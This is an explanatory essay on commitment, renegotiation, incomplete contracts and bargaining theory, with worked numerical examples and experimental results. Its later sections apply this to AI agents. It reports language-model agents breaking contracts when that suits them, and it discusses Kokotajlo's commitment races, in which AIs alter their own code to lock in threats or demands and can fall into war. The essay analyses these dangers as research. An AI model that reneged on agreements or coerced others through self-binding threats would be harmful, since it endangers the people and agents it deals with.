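The possibility of settling also weakens threats. Suppose Ada, whose farm is upstream, threatens to close her sluice for ten weeks unless Ben pays her. Keeping it closed costs her 1 a week and him 5. If she were certain to keep it closed for the full ten weeks, Ben would pay up to 50 to prevent this.

Now suppose they can talk again after the first week. Reopening the sluice would save Ben 45 and Ada 9. If they split this gain of 54 evenly, Ben pays Ada 18. Refusing Ada's original demand therefore costs him 5 + 18 = 23, and she can't get more than that by threatening him. Ben would pay even less if he were the better bargainer. The threat still partly works, because the remaining harm gives Ben a reason to pay. Settling late also leaves them with the first week's losses, which they could avoid if they could simulate the conflict and accept its result.

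Threats don't lose force in this way if they leave no time for talks or if carrying them out benefits the threatener. Schelling's driver who threatens to ram another car would do all the damage at once, and Ada benefits from taking a year off from cleaning the ditch. Threats of long strikes and trade embargoes are more likely to lose force, because these keep harming both sides, who can end them at any time. The same is true of the threat in a climate treaty that all members will stop cooperating if one leaves.

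Threats that rely on a contract with someone else have the same weakness. Dewatripont (1988), in *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts with Third Parties*, describes a firm that tries to keep a rival out of its market by promising its workers high severance pay. The severance pay is so high that the firm would rather keep producing at full capacity than dismiss them, and that level of output would make entry unprofitable. But if the rival enters anyway, the firm and its workers both gain by cancelling the severance pay and cutting output. When everyone has the same information, the rival can foresee this, so the contract does not deter it.

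### How to keep an agreement closed

Two parties who expect to be tempted to change their contract could agree to pay an outsider a large sum if they do. Dewatripont and Maskin point out that the outsider may take a bribe to release them, which was also the weakness of the house buyer's bet. Under the original offer of 100 for success and 0 for failure, the employer and the worker together gain 16 by removing the risk once the worker has made the effort. The outsider gets nothing if the contract stays unchanged, so may accept 5 to waive a penalty of 50. The parties need an outsider who will refuse bribes, and it takes effort to build a reputation for that. Dewatripont and Maskin expect a market for such people where the need is great enough.

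Delegation has a similar weakness. Suppose the firm that chooses its output first commits to 6 units by hiring a manager whose contract penalizes making any other amount. Once the rival has settled on 3, the first firm could raise its profit from 18 to 20.25 by making only 4.5. The owner and the manager can cancel the penalty and share the extra 2.25, so a rival who expects this won't limit its output to 3.

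Fulghieri and Nagarajan (1992), in *Financial Contracts as Lasting Commitments*, contrast such contracts with investments in plant, which a firm cannot undo as quickly. A new plant is a more convincing commitment, but the firm has to pay for it and is stuck with it if demand falls. Private information can also make a contract last. In Dewatripont's case, if the firm or its workers know something the other doesn't, they may be unable to agree on a cut in output, and the rival stays out. But if the rival does enter, the firm goes on producing too much.

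Norms can sometimes block a fresh start without an outsider. Farrell and Maskin describe a model by the economist Geir Asheim in which either party can insist at any time on returning to the original plan. Suppose Ben has cheated, and the plan calls for a punishment that hurts both him and Ada. If Ada pretends to accept a fresh start, she can cheat him and then demand a return to the plan. She escapes punishment because both of them had departed from the plan. Ben foresees this, so he would rather take his punishment than agree to a fresh start. The drawback is that when someone does cheat, the punishment is carried out and both of them suffer.

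A contract with more signatories is usually harder to change, since each can refuse. In a model by Dewatripont and Maskin, spreading credit among several lenders has a similar effect. A bad project costs 1 now and 1 next year, and returns 1.5 at the end. It loses 0.5 overall, but once the first 1 has been spent, a lender gains by putting in another 1 to get 1.5 back. An entrepreneur who expects this second loan may start the project anyway. If the first lender has no money left, the entrepreneur has to find another, who knows less about the project and is less likely to lend. This discourages bad projects, but it also discourages good ones that take a long time to pay off, so the model predicts too much concern with quick returns.

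Adding signatories can also weaken an agreement. Farrell and Maskin doubt that their tests are adequate for more than two players, because a smaller group might renegotiate without the rest. A treaty that requires everyone's consent to formal changes may still lose its force if half the members quietly agree not to punish one another.

Another method is to avoid learning what would make renegotiation attractive. Suppose the owner of the machine serves a crowd of anonymous customers and can't tell who refused last month. The owner learns nothing about any particular customer from a refusal, so they can keep charging 10 and earn the full 16 on average. Dewatripont and Maskin (1995), in *Contractual contingencies and renegotiation*, find that the owner of a firm may deliberately limit what they can monitor about a manager for this kind of reason. The drawback is that the owner can't base the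 manager's pay on anything they can't see.

Software may make agreements even harder to change. *Can Blockchain Solve the Holdup Problem in Contracts*, by Holden and Malani, argues that a contract can be impossible to renegotiate if it runs automatically on a shared ledger that no one can alter. Such contracts could matter for AI agents that trade with one another. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) finds that agents built on current language models break contracts when it suits them, and concludes that they will need real institutional incentives to comply. Penalties for breach would deter an agent from abandoning a contract alone, but would not stop two agents from agreeing to cancel a term.

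An unalterable contract would stop both, but Köksal and Sarel (2024), in *The Smart Contracts Trilemma*, warn that its harmful effects, intended or not, may last indefinitely. If Ada and Ben's contract mistakenly kept their sluices shut during a drought, they couldn't open them even if both wanted to.

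## How much should an early agreement leave open?

Ada and Ben could have opened their sluices in the drought if their contract had not covered droughts, or had named someone to decide what to do during a drought. Economists call an agreement incomplete if it has no rule for some circumstances that may arise, and nearly all real contracts are incomplete.

Sometimes the parties never thought of the circumstance. Philosophers call it awareness growth when they later do. Sometimes they thought of it but decided it was too unlikely to be worth a lawyer's time. They may also know that no judge could tell whether it had happened, which is the central difficulty in Hart and Moore's *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation* (1988). Ada and Ben might both recognize soil that is too dry for planting, but a court hearing the case months later would have to take someone's word for it.

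Hart (2017), in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, gives the example of American private prisons. Government contracts with the prison companies cover food, hygiene, health care and work in some detail, but leave large gaps about the use of force and the quality of the guards. A company can therefore save money by hiring cheap guards who don't know how to handle violence.

### The hold-up problem

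A gap does particular harm when one side has to spend money before the parties fill it. Hart imagines a power plant next to a coal mine. Suppose the plant's owner can pay 30 for a boiler designed for this mine's coal, and the boiler creates a surplus of 50 for the two sides to share, a net gain of 20. If the two sides haven't settled the price of the coal, they will bargain over it after the owner has spent the 30, when that money can no longer affect the result. If they split the 50 evenly, the owner gets 25 and has lost 5. An owner who foresees this doesn't buy the boiler, and the net gain is lost.

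Economists call this the hold-up problem. In the standard models, both sides know everything relevant by the time they bargain, so they don't lose worthwhile sales as Myerson and Satterthwaite's buyer and seller did. But the prospect of bargaining later has already discouraged the investment.

The two sides can solve this by fixing a price in advance. If the price gives the mine 10 of the 50, the plant's owner keeps 40 and comes out 10 ahead. The mine could instead pay the owner 10 up front to install the boiler, which would leave the owner with a gain of 5, but a court may not be able to tell whether the boiler suits this mine's coal. A fixed price helps only if the contract describes the coal well enough. If the contract doesn't mention ash content and it turns out to matter ten years later, the mine may be within its rights to deliver high-ash coal, which is cheaper to dig but more expensive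 to burn, and can demand a high price for switching to coal with less ash.

Sanford Grossman and Hart proposed in 1986 that parties who can't settle a decision in advance can still agree on who will make it. They called the right to make such decisions a residual control right, and argued that owning something means having that right over it. If the plant's owner buys the mine at the start, the owner can order low-ash coal. The price paid for the mine is the same with or without the boiler, so the owner has every reason to buy the boiler.

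The drawback is that the mine's manager now has a boss. Suppose the manager could develop a method that saves 20, at a personal cost of 12. A manager who owned the mine would keep the saving and gain 8. An employee needs permission, and if the boss demands half the saving in return, the employee would lose 2 and so wouldn't develop the method. The merger is still worthwhile, because it gains 20 from the boiler and loses only 8. If the method cost 32 and saved 60, the merger would lose 28 and gain only 20, so the two businesses should stay separate. Buying the mine also achieves little if nobody else could run it, because the manager could then demand a huge salary.

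The right to decide can pass from one party to the other depending on what happens. Hart cites a study of venture capital by Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg, who found that many contracts give the investor control if a young company's earnings or net worth fall below a set level, and leave the founder more control as the company does better.

### Writing the rules for renegotiation

Parties who expect to renegotiate can also agree in advance on how to do it. Aghion, Dewatripont and Rey (1994), in *Renegotiation Design with Unverifiable Information*, show that the parties can typically achieve efficient investment and the best sharing of risk if the contract fixes what happens when talks fail and gives one side all the bargaining power.

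Suppose the plant's owner has all the bargaining power and that, if talks fail, the mine must deliver 100 tonnes of coal at a price that leaves it a profit of 10. The owner then needs to offer the mine only 10 to get a better arrangement and keeps the other 40, so the boiler is worth buying. The mine's manager also has a reason to invest. Cutting the cost per tonne by 0.1 raises the mine's profit on the 100 tonnes from 10 to 20, so the owner must offer at least 20. If the plant will need about 100 tonnes on average, the manager's reward roughly equals the saving.

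Both terms can take familiar legal forms. A specific-performance clause lets a court order the delivery. A penalty for delay weakens the bargaining position of whoever has to pay it. Instead of facing a penalty, that party can deposit a sum that it gets back without interest once the two sides agree, so each month of arguing costs it a month's interest. Hart, however, knows of few real contracts that assign bargaining power.

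### Do unforeseen events matter?

It is odd that the plant's owner can't describe the kinds of coal that will matter in ten years but knows that the bargaining will leave them with 25. Maskin and Tirole (1999) raise this objection in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, arguing that people who can forecast their possible payoffs, and how likely each one is, don't need to describe or even foresee the events behind them. They can base the contract on payoffs and fill in the physical details later. Models of hold-up already assume that people can make such forecasts, since otherwise nobody would fear being held up.

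This requires the parties to report honestly on facts that no court can check. Hart describes a procedure that would make them do so. Suppose the contract is meant to pay the mine's manager according to the cost of the coal, which both sides will know. The manager announces a cost, and the plant's owner either accepts it or challenges it by naming a lower one. After a challenge, the manager pays a large fine to an outsider and may supply the coal at a price halfway between the two figures. If the manager supplies it, the outsider gives the fine to the owner. If the manager refuses, the owner must also pay the outsider a fine.

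Suppose the true cost is 10 and the manager announces 16. The owner challenges with 10, which sets the price at 13. The manager gains 3 by supplying the coal, and doing so exposes the lie. A manager whose cost was 16 would lose 3 and refuse. The owner therefore challenges only false announcements, so the manager announces the true cost and nobody pays a fine. The contract rewards the manager for cutting costs, which had seemed to require owning the mine.

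Hart and Moore answered with their own model in *Foundations of incomplete contracts* (1998), and the economist Ilya Segal reached a similar result. According to Hart, the reply needs three assumptions: neither side minds risk, they cannot use an outsider, and they can always renegotiate after the procedure has ended. To see why renegotiation matters, suppose the coal in the example is worth 30 to the plant. The lying manager can refuse to supply it at 13, because both sides will still want to trade afterwards. If they then split the gain evenly, the price will be 20, and the manager will earn 10 instead of 3. Honest and dishonest managers now both refuse, so the test does not show who is lying.

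The other two assumptions rule out ways around this. If an outsider were involved, the parties could arrange penalties that neither of them collects. If one of them disliked risk, a well-designed lottery could have the same effect, because it would hurt that person without enriching the other.

Hart admits he is uncomfortable with such strong assumptions. But he knows of no contract that uses a procedure like Maskin and Tirole's, 18 years after they published it, and concludes that people are not rational enough for this kind of theory to describe them. That conclusion may be too quick, because Hart also cites work showing that the procedure can break down if the parties are even slightly unsure what the other knows, which would give rational people a good reason to avoid it.

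Much of the dispute depends on whether parties can bind themselves not to renegotiate. Schmitz (2005) notes that economists who study incomplete contracts often say parties can't, while others propose institutional changes that would let them. The unalterable software contracts that Holden and Malani describe would be one such change, and would strengthen Maskin and Tirole's argument.

### Contracts as reference points

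In 2008 Hart and John Moore proposed a different reason to settle terms early, which is that people quarrel over whatever they leave open. They assumed that a party who feels badly treated will "shade", meaning do the job grudgingly while staying within the contract. They also assumed that people accept terms set by a competitive market as fair. Once the contract is signed, each party feels entitled to the best outcome it allows, but to nothing outside it.

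Suppose a buyer values an item at 20. It will cost the seller either 10 or 16, and both will learn which, but a court won't. A flexible contract lets the buyer choose any price from 10 to 16 after learning the cost. When the cost is 10, the buyer pays 10. The seller had hoped for 16, feels cheated of 6, and shades its performance in response. If this costs the buyer half of the 6, the buyer's gain falls from 10 to 7. A rigid price of 10 prevents the shading, but then there is no sale when the cost is 16. If the high cost has a probability of 0.2, the buyer expects to gain 8 from the rigid contract and 6.4 from the flexible one. If the probability is 0.5, the figures are 5 and 5.5. The rigid contract is better for the buyer as long as the probability is below 3/7.

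A rigid price of 16 would ensure a sale at either cost without a quarrel. The buyer could recover the seller's extra profit by charging the seller in advance for the contract, but only if they have the money.

Fehr, Hart and Zehnder (2011), in *Contracts as Reference Points*, tested the theory on 328 students in Zurich. In each of 15 rounds, the experimenters formed new groups of two buyers and two sellers. An item was worth 140 to a buyer, and cost a seller 20 with probability 0.8 and 80 otherwise. Each buyer first chose a rigid or a flexible contract. The sellers then competed for it in an auction that began at 35 and rose until one of them accepted. Under a rigid contract, the auction set the price. Under a flexible one, it set only the minimum, and once both sides knew the cost, the buyer could choose any price from that minimum to 140. A rigid price was too low to cover a cost of 80,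 so in that case the two sides did not trade and each got 10.

After seeing the price, the seller could choose to deliver low quality. This cost the seller 5 and the buyer 40, so a seller who cared only about money would never do it. If all the students had been like that, buyers would have expected to earn 93 from flexible contracts and 86 from rigid ones, but the actual results were different.

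| | Rigid contract | Flexible contract |
|---|---|---|
| Average price when the cost was low | 40.7 | 51.1 |
| Normal quality when the cost was low | 94% | 75% |
| Normal quality when the cost was high | no trade | 70% |
| Buyer's average profit | 77.9 | 68.9 |
| Seller's average profit | 18.1 | 27.2 |

Sellers with flexible contracts earned more but did worse work. A simple dislike of inequality can't explain this, since the rigid contracts were more unequal. Of the 68 sellers, 27 never delivered low quality, 24 delivered it only under flexible contracts, and 10 clearly contradicted the theory. Buyers chose rigid contracts half the time, and many who chose flexible ones said they were afraid of ending up with only 10.

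The table also shows that a buyer and seller together earned about 96 under either contract. Buyers gained about as much from rigid prices as sellers lost. The experiment is good evidence that fixing prices early prevents resentment, but it doesn't show that doing so makes the two sides better off overall.

Competition mattered. When a computer drew the prices at random from the earlier auction results, normal quality under rigid contracts fell from 94 to 84 percent. It fell to 67 percent in *Contracts, Reference Points, and Competition*, where Fehr and colleagues told the buyer the price before the buyer chose the type of contract. Sellers seem to accept a low price set by a market more readily than one a buyer has knowingly locked in. This is a concern for parties such as Ada and Ben, who have no market price by which to judge what is fair, though Hart mentions one study in which people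 treated contract terms as fair even without competition.

Fehr and colleagues later let the parties talk and renegotiate. According to Hart, flexible contracts did better when buyers could explain in advance how they would set the price, but the trade-off remained. Rigid contracts improved when buyers could offer a new price after a rise in costs. Some sellers still shaded because they didn't get the whole gain, but the sales went through. When costs were low, sellers didn't expect a better offer and didn't resent not getting one. Flexible contracts did better than rigid ones in a somewhat different experiment by Jordi Brandts, Matthew Ellman and Gary Charness, in which people could write to each other freely. A rigid price may therefore be most useful to people who can't easily explain themselves.

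An early term can also make later changes harder. Organizations and Markets' *Hart on Incomplete Contracts* (2013) summarizes a paper in which Maija Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart argue that parties leave some gaps on purpose, because explicit clauses can hinder renegotiation. In related work, they find that an old contract makes the next one easy to agree on if little has changed, but that after large changes, ideas of fairness taken from the old contract may prevent a trade that would benefit both sides.

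### Freedom up to a limit

An early contract can narrow the possible outcomes without choosing one. Hart and Moore (2004), in *Agreeing Now to Agree Later*, treat a contract as a list of outcomes. The parties commit early not to consider anything off the list, and later bargain freely over what is on it. Fehr and colleagues' experiment suggests that shortening the list can help. When they lowered the highest price in flexible contracts from 140 to 95, just enough to cover a seller's high costs, sellers provided normal quality in 95 percent of high-cost cases, up from 70 percent, even though they were paid slightly less. Buyers' profits rose at both levels of cost, and the share of buyers choosing rigid contracts fell from 50 to 37 percent.

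Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, study how much freedom to leave someone who will learn something useful but will also be tempted to misuse it. Suppose a person has 180 to spend over two months. They don't yet know how urgent their needs will be in the first month, and nobody else will be able to check. If they spend c in the first month and k in the second, their utility, as they see it in advance, is

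θU(c) + W(k),

where θ measures the urgency. When the first month comes, temptation makes them maximize θU(c) + βW(k) instead, with β below 1. If a court could observe θ, they could sign a contract that fixed their spending for every value of it. Since it can't, all they can do is rule out some amounts in advance.

Amador and colleagues prove that the best rule always includes a minimum level of saving, which here means a cap on first-month spending. If U and W are logarithms, β is 0.8, and θ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5, the best cap is 100.

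| Urgency θ | Best spending, judged in advance | Spending without a cap | Spending with a cap of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60 | 69 | 69 |
| 1 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| 1.25 | 100 | 110 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 108 | 117 | 100 |

Even the most urgent need justifies spending only 108, so allowing more than that would serve no purpose. The best cap is lower still, because most people who want to spend nearly 108 have needs that justify less. If θₚ is the urgency at which the cap starts to bind, it satisfies

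θₚ/β = E[θ | θ ≥ θₚ].

The cap should equal the spending the person would choose in advance for the average need among the cases where the cap binds. Here it binds for needs from 1 to 1.5, the average is 1.25, and the best spending for that need is 100.

Without temptation, a cap is unnecessary, and the stronger the temptation, the lower the best cap. If β is 0.6, the best cap is about 93. If β is 0.5, it is 90, which leaves no freedom because even someone with the least urgent needs would want to spend that much. The person can impose a cap on themselves by putting part of the money in an account that stays closed until the second month.

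A cap alone is the best rule only if the likelihood of needs doesn't fall too steeply as they become more urgent. Otherwise, forbidding a range of amounts in the middle may help. Someone who wants to spend an amount in that range must then choose its lower or upper end. If small needs are much more common than large ones, more people will move down than up, and the gain from reducing their overspending can outweigh the harm to those who move up. In some cases the best rule makes people waste part of their money if they choose certain amounts.

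The same model applies when one party makes the rule and another makes the choice. Amador and colleagues give the example of citizens who want public spending to respond to real needs but know that governments value spending more than they do. Under the same condition, the best fiscal constitution caps spending and lets the government choose any amount up to the cap.

The cap still does harm in the example when the need really is 1.5. Halac and Yared, in *Commitment vs Flexibility with Costly Verification*, add an audit that reveals the true need at a cost. If audits are cheap enough, the best rule is a cap with an escape clause that lets anyone sufficiently constrained by the cap ask for an audit and then do what the facts justify. If audits are more expensive, auditing only intermediate choices may be better. Ada and Ben could use an escape clause for their river. Each farmer could take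 water up to an agreed limit, and more once someone they both trust had tested the soil.

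## Why might agents commit before they know enough?

Ada and Ben would jointly write both the limit on their water and the exception to it. Someone who commits alone to get a better deal from the other side would rather leave no exceptions. Schelling observed that if the other side can see a loophole in a threat, they will expect the threatener to use it. Someone committing alone also wants to commit before the other side does, which may be long before they know whether the commitment is wise.

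### The power to bind oneself

In the bargains Schelling studied, any price within some range would suit both sides better than no sale. Each side would give way if it were sure the other wouldn't, so reasoning alone can't settle the price, but a commitment can. Suppose union leaders want $2 an hour and expect management to offer $1.60. They tell their members that the firm can easily pay $2 and that only an incompetent negotiator would accept less. They could now lose their jobs by compromising, and if management can see this, it has to choose between paying $2 and facing a strike.

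In his 1956 essay, Schelling studies the tactic in its pure form by imagining a society in which anyone can make an offer final by adding "cross my heart". If both sides know each other's limits, whoever says it first wins, so both have a motive to hurry. If they bargain by letter, someone known to be out of reach has the advantage, because no message can arrive in time to stop them from committing. The main check on hurrying is the risk that two final offers will cross in the post, which Schelling gives as a reason not to sign one.

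Real commitments are much vaguer. Schelling found it remarkable that people and nations have no simple, universal way to make them. They rely on reputation, public opinion or the law, and often neither side knows how binding these are. The vagueness can be useful when two commitments clash. A firm that has committed to linking wages to "productivity" can reinterpret the word and concede without embarrassment, and the union may even help it find a new interpretation.

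### When two commitments collide

In 1982 Crawford turned Schelling's account into a formal model, which *Bargaining with uncertain commitment* (Dutta, 2011) describes and simplifies. Two people divide a pie of size 1, and each names a share without seeing the other's demand. If the demands add up to more than 1, each privately learns how much they would lose by backing down, then decides whether to do so. In the simplified version, this loss is larger than the whole pie with probability q and zero otherwise. If both stand firm, they get nothing. If both back down, each takes what the other offered and they split the rest.

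Suppose q is 0.4 and one person demands half. The other could also demand half and be sure of getting it, but demanding 0.75 would bring 0.525 on average, because the first person will often back down. An even split is therefore unstable. If q is 0.8, demanding 0.75 brings only 0.225 on average, and neither person has a reason to demand more than half.

Weak commitments can be more dangerous than strong ones, because an opponent who will probably back down is worth challenging. Crawford found that if the chance of a high cost is low enough, every equilibrium carries some risk of breakdown. In Dutta's version, this happens whenever q is below one half. Strong commitments don't guarantee agreement, since for any q strictly between 0 and 1 there is also an equilibrium in which both people ask for too much.

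In *Disagreement and authority*, Ellingsen and Miettinen (2007) assume that commitments always hold but that making one slightly lowers a party's payoff. Each party then does best to accept what is left, without committing, if its opponent has committed, and to demand nearly everything otherwise. Either one side gets everything or, in the only equilibrium that treats both sides alike, they probably fail to agree.

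In 2008 Ellingsen and Miettinen allowed commitments to fail by chance, which made a clash even harder to avoid. Miettinen and Perea (2010), in *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, explain that even a small chance of failure tempts the other side to bet on being the only one whose commitment holds. Suppose each attempt holds with probability 0.9, and two uncommitted people split the pie evenly. If your opponent tries to commit to taking everything, you can expect 0.05 of the pie by staying flexible, or 0.095, less the small cost of committing, by trying to take everything too. So both try, and 81 percent of the time both commitments hold and neither gets anything.

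Dutta objects that in this model a person whose attempt to commit fails must back down, whatever the other does. Someone who would lose little by backing down would still rather let the other person do it. Dutta therefore studies bargainers who would lose the same amount by backing down, and who learn that amount almost exactly before deciding whether to do so. The loss can be small, large or anything in between. A greedy demand then has the further drawback of making the other side more likely to stand firm, because that side has less to gain by giving in. In this version, no equilibrium involves a breakdown.

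How long commitments last also matters. In Miettinen and Perea's own model, the two sides take turns making offers, and every commitment lapses at the end of the round. They agree immediately, and the first proposer doesn't need to commit, because they can see what the responder has committed to and offer exactly that. If a payoff in the next round is worth 0.9 as much as one now, and committing costs almost nothing, the first proposer gets about 47 percent and the responder about 53 percent.

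When more than two parties bargain, the voting rule matters too. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* finds that if everyone must consent, there is always an equilibrium in which the parties waste some of the gains. No such equilibrium exists under majority rule, probably because the others can leave out anyone who has committed to demanding too much.

People in a laboratory commit less aggressively than these theories predict. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, had pairs divide 12 euros. One person proposed a division, and if the deal failed, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. Responders who could commit in advance to a minimum could have demanded 10 euros, but most asked for about half of the 12. When both sides could commit, proposers tended to commit to half as well. By the late rounds hardly any of these deals failed,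 whereas pairs who could not commit still wasted a significant amount of the money.

Chlaß and Miettinen think that reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity best explain the results. If so, the experiment is reassuring about people who share a sense of fairness and are dividing small sums, but much less so about agents that may have different ideas of fairness, or none.

### The argument for commitment races

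Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* applies Schelling's reasoning to AI agents that can alter their own code. The argument concerns what Kokotajlo calls consequentialists, agents that choose acts only by their expected consequences and don't care how the present situation came about.

1. A consequentialist will threaten another agent if it expects that agent to give in and not retaliate.
2. A consequentialist will also give in to a credible threat, however unfairly it arose, unless giving in would damage its reputation too much.
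3. An agent that commits first can therefore largely control what a consequentialist does later.
4. So each agent wants to commit before it learns of the others' commitments, either to make demands or to protect itself from them.
5. The sooner an agent commits, the less it knows about the world and about the others, and the more likely it is to commit to something foolish or incompatible with what another has chosen.

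Kokotajlo concludes that agents may commit much sooner than would be good for them as a group, sometimes with disastrous results.

As in Chicken, committing "first" means committing before learning about the other agent, not earlier by the clock. An agent can learn about another without receiving a message, by working out what the other will do, and this also gives it a reason to give way. Agents may therefore be under pressure to commit before they have thought hard about each other. One drastic way to do so is to become an updateless agent, which follows the plan that looked best from its prior. Kokotajlo compares becoming one to making many commitments at once.

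The defensive motive can cause as much trouble as the aggressive one. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each decide, after a little thought, to punish anyone who bullies them. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope for. When they meet years later, their commitments lock them into all-out war.

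The two definitions can lead to very different splits. Suppose the AIs have 100 units of computing power to share, but the second can use only 50 of them, and both get nothing if they fight. The Nash solution gives them 50 each. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives the first about 67 and the second about 33, which is two thirds of the most each could get. If the first AI believes in Kalai-Smorodinsky and the second in Nash, their requests add up to 117. Each AI then thinks the other is bullying it, though both are asking only for what they consider fair.

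The second premise seems the most doubtful. An agent that refuses unfair demands, even when refusing leaves it worse off, gives others less reason to make them. But this deters others only if they know about the policy before they commit, so the agent still has a reason to adopt it early. It also has to define "unfair", and Kokotajlo's two AIs ended up at war because of their definitions.

### A race between two drivers

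The game of Chicken shows how much harm a race to commit can do. Suppose Ada and Ben are driving towards each other, and each must decide, without seeing the other's choice, whether to lock the steering wheel straight ahead or wait. If both lock, they crash and each gets −10. If only one locks, the other sees this in time and swerves. The one who locked gets 0 and the one who swerved gets −1. If both wait, they talk and agree to swerve together, and each gets −0.5.

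Let q be the probability that Ben locks. Ada expects −10q if she locks and −q − 0.5(1 − q) if she waits. In the equilibrium where both drivers behave alike, these must be equal:

−10q = −q − 0.5(1 − q), so q = 1/19.

Each expects about −0.53, whereas they would get −0.5 if nobody could lock. The ability to lock makes both slightly worse off, even though each uses it as well as possible. The next table shows what happens if the payoff from a crash changes.

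| Cost of a crash to each driver | Chance that each locks | Chance of a crash | Each expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1/199 | 0.003% | −0.503 |
| 10 | 1/19 | 0.3% | −0.53 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 11% | −0.67 |

The drivers lose more when the crash is milder, because they are so much more willing to risk it. In this model, a conflict that would destroy both sides does little harm, as long as both understand the danger and judge each other correctly.

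They may not. Ada should lock if she thinks Ben's chance of locking is below 1/19, and wait if she thinks it is higher. If both drivers put the other's chance at 1 in 20, both lock and crash for certain. If both put it at 1 in 18, neither locks. Agents that have never met, and that have avoided learning about each other, have little evidence for choosing between such estimates. (The lopsided equilibria, in which one driver always locks and the other always waits, avoid crashes, but strangers would need some way of knowing which role was theirs.)

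The model also leaves out most of what an agent could learn by waiting. Suppose two drivers who wait will find another road, worth 0.1 to each. If they know this, neither will lock, because even a successful lock brings only 0. Racing to lock makes sense only if the winner gets more than each side would get if both waited. But drivers who don't know about the other road may still lock, and then they never find it.

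Finally, the model assumes that the drivers reach an agreement if both wait. If they couldn't, they would be playing ordinary Chicken, where they might expect −0.53 anyway, and a ban on locking would then gain them nothing.

### Demanding 60 percent

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between powerful AIs, gave a similar example in April 2026. Two AIs want the same resource. Each can build a successor that is bound to demand 60 percent of it, but needs time to verify what the other has built. During that delay, both may build such a successor and learn too late that their demands add up to 120 percent of the resource.

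Suppose that two AIs split a resource evenly if both wait, that one that waits accepts 40 percent if the other has locked in a demand for 60, and that both get nothing if both lock. By the same calculation as for the drivers, each locks with probability 1/5. They clash 4 percent of the time, and each expects 48 percent of the resource instead of 50. If they could lock in only a demand for 90 percent, each would lock with probability 4/5. They would then clash 64 percent of the time, and each would expect only 18 percent. The larger demand makes locking more tempting because an AI that locks alone gets more and one that waits while the other locks gets less.

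An AI could try to avoid the clash by promising to withdraw its demand if it conflicts with the other AI's. The Center on Long-Term Risk warns that the other AI might exploit this promise by demanding more.

### Reputation and foresight

Threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today, but they may be more common among AIs. Kokotajlo accepts that reputation usually prevents them when little is at stake. Even a child who cares only about consequences won't hand over lunch money if doing so will attract more bullies. But an AI that expects to meet only one powerful rival, or to lose everything if it resists, has less reason to protect its reputation. It may also be able to make a devastating and credible commitment just by changing its code. Few people can bind themselves like that, which may be part of the reason Schelling's vague, negotiable commitments are as safe as they are.

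Reputation can also help the side making the threat. Schelling notes that an insurance company can threaten to sue more convincingly than a private citizen, because it has future cases to consider. An AI that negotiates with thousands of others might likewise carry out a threat even when doing so hurts it, to show that it always follows through. Reputation therefore seems to protect agents best where bullies have many potential partners to lose and victims can easily find out how a bully has behaved.

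Another objection is that any AI capable enough to cause a disaster would be capable enough to foresee this one. Kokotajlo replies that an agent may commit before it has become wise enough to do so. He compares this to the centipede game, in which two players take turns and the prize grows with every turn, but either can end the game by taking the larger share. Both gain if they keep going for a while, yet each wants to stop just before the other does. Understanding the problem doesn't remove it, since Ada and Ben understand their situation perfectly and still lock one time in 19.

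Capable agents might nevertheless find better options than committing early or waiting. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects that AIs will probably use methods that make conflict less harmful. But it thinks early AIs, or the people controlling them, might rule these methods out by making crude commitments too soon, and it doubts that general progress in AI will necessarily bring careful reasoning about unfamiliar kinds of bargaining. This worry seems reasonable, because an agent can be very good at problems it faces alone and still misjudge how another agent will respond.

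### Is there really a hurry?

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, disputes a different part of the argument. It argues that agents that learn about each other by simulating each other have no need to rush. An agent must settle its commitment before it reads the other agent's, and it must not think for so long that others no longer have the computing power to simulate it. Within those limits, it can think for as long as it likes.

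This would solve only part of the problem. Ada and Ben have no deadline in the locking model either. Extra time helps an agent choose a sensible demand, but an agent that refuses to look can't find out what the other has demanded. The post acknowledges that such demands may overlap, and proposes a penalty that grows with the overlap, so that a small mistake doesn't lead to war.

Suppose each side wants 51 percent of a pie and will let the other have 49. They first take 50 each. Each then destroys whatever the other holds above 49, plus half a point for every point by which its own final share falls short of 51. Both end up with 47, so each loses three points by asking for one too many. The second part of the penalty deters gambling. Without it, one side could demand 70, hoping the other had asked for only 30, and still get 49 if the guess was wrong.

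The scheme works much less well for large overlaps. If both sides want 60 and apply the same rule, each ends up with 20, and if both want two thirds or more, nothing is left. The post relies on superintelligent agents guessing each other's demands closely. They may do so where an even split is the obvious answer, but it is less likely where they have different ideas of fairness, like the AIs that disagreed about bullying.

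Within days, the post's author had become less confident. One worry was that an agent might be unable to think carefully about what to demand without accidentally imagining the other agent accurately enough to be influenced by it. Agents that reason in similar ways could find this hard to avoid, since each could predict the other by examining itself.

The author then found a flaw that might be fatal. An agent that has sworn never to give in could improve its plan by making an exception and giving in to opponents that became completely unyielding before they knew about the exception. This saves it from some pointless fights and can't encourage anyone to become unyielding, because the exception doesn't apply to those who know about it. But if other agents have adopted this exception, an agent that makes itself unyielding will win if it does so before learning about them, but not after.

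## Can conditional commitments remove the need to commit early?

An exception for opponents that are already unyielding makes a commitment conditional, because the agent's behaviour then depends on what others have committed to. Agents that could bind themselves to sensible rules of this kind might have less reason to commit early.

### Programs that read each other

Suppose Ada and Ben will share their ditch for only one more year, so neither can punish the other later. As before, each gets 2 if both clean it and 0 if neither does. If only one cleans, the cleaner gets −1 and the other gets 3. An unconditional commitment by Ada won't get Ben to clean, because he does better by skipping whether she is bound to clean or to skip. She needs a rule such as "I clean if you are bound to this same rule, and otherwise I skip".

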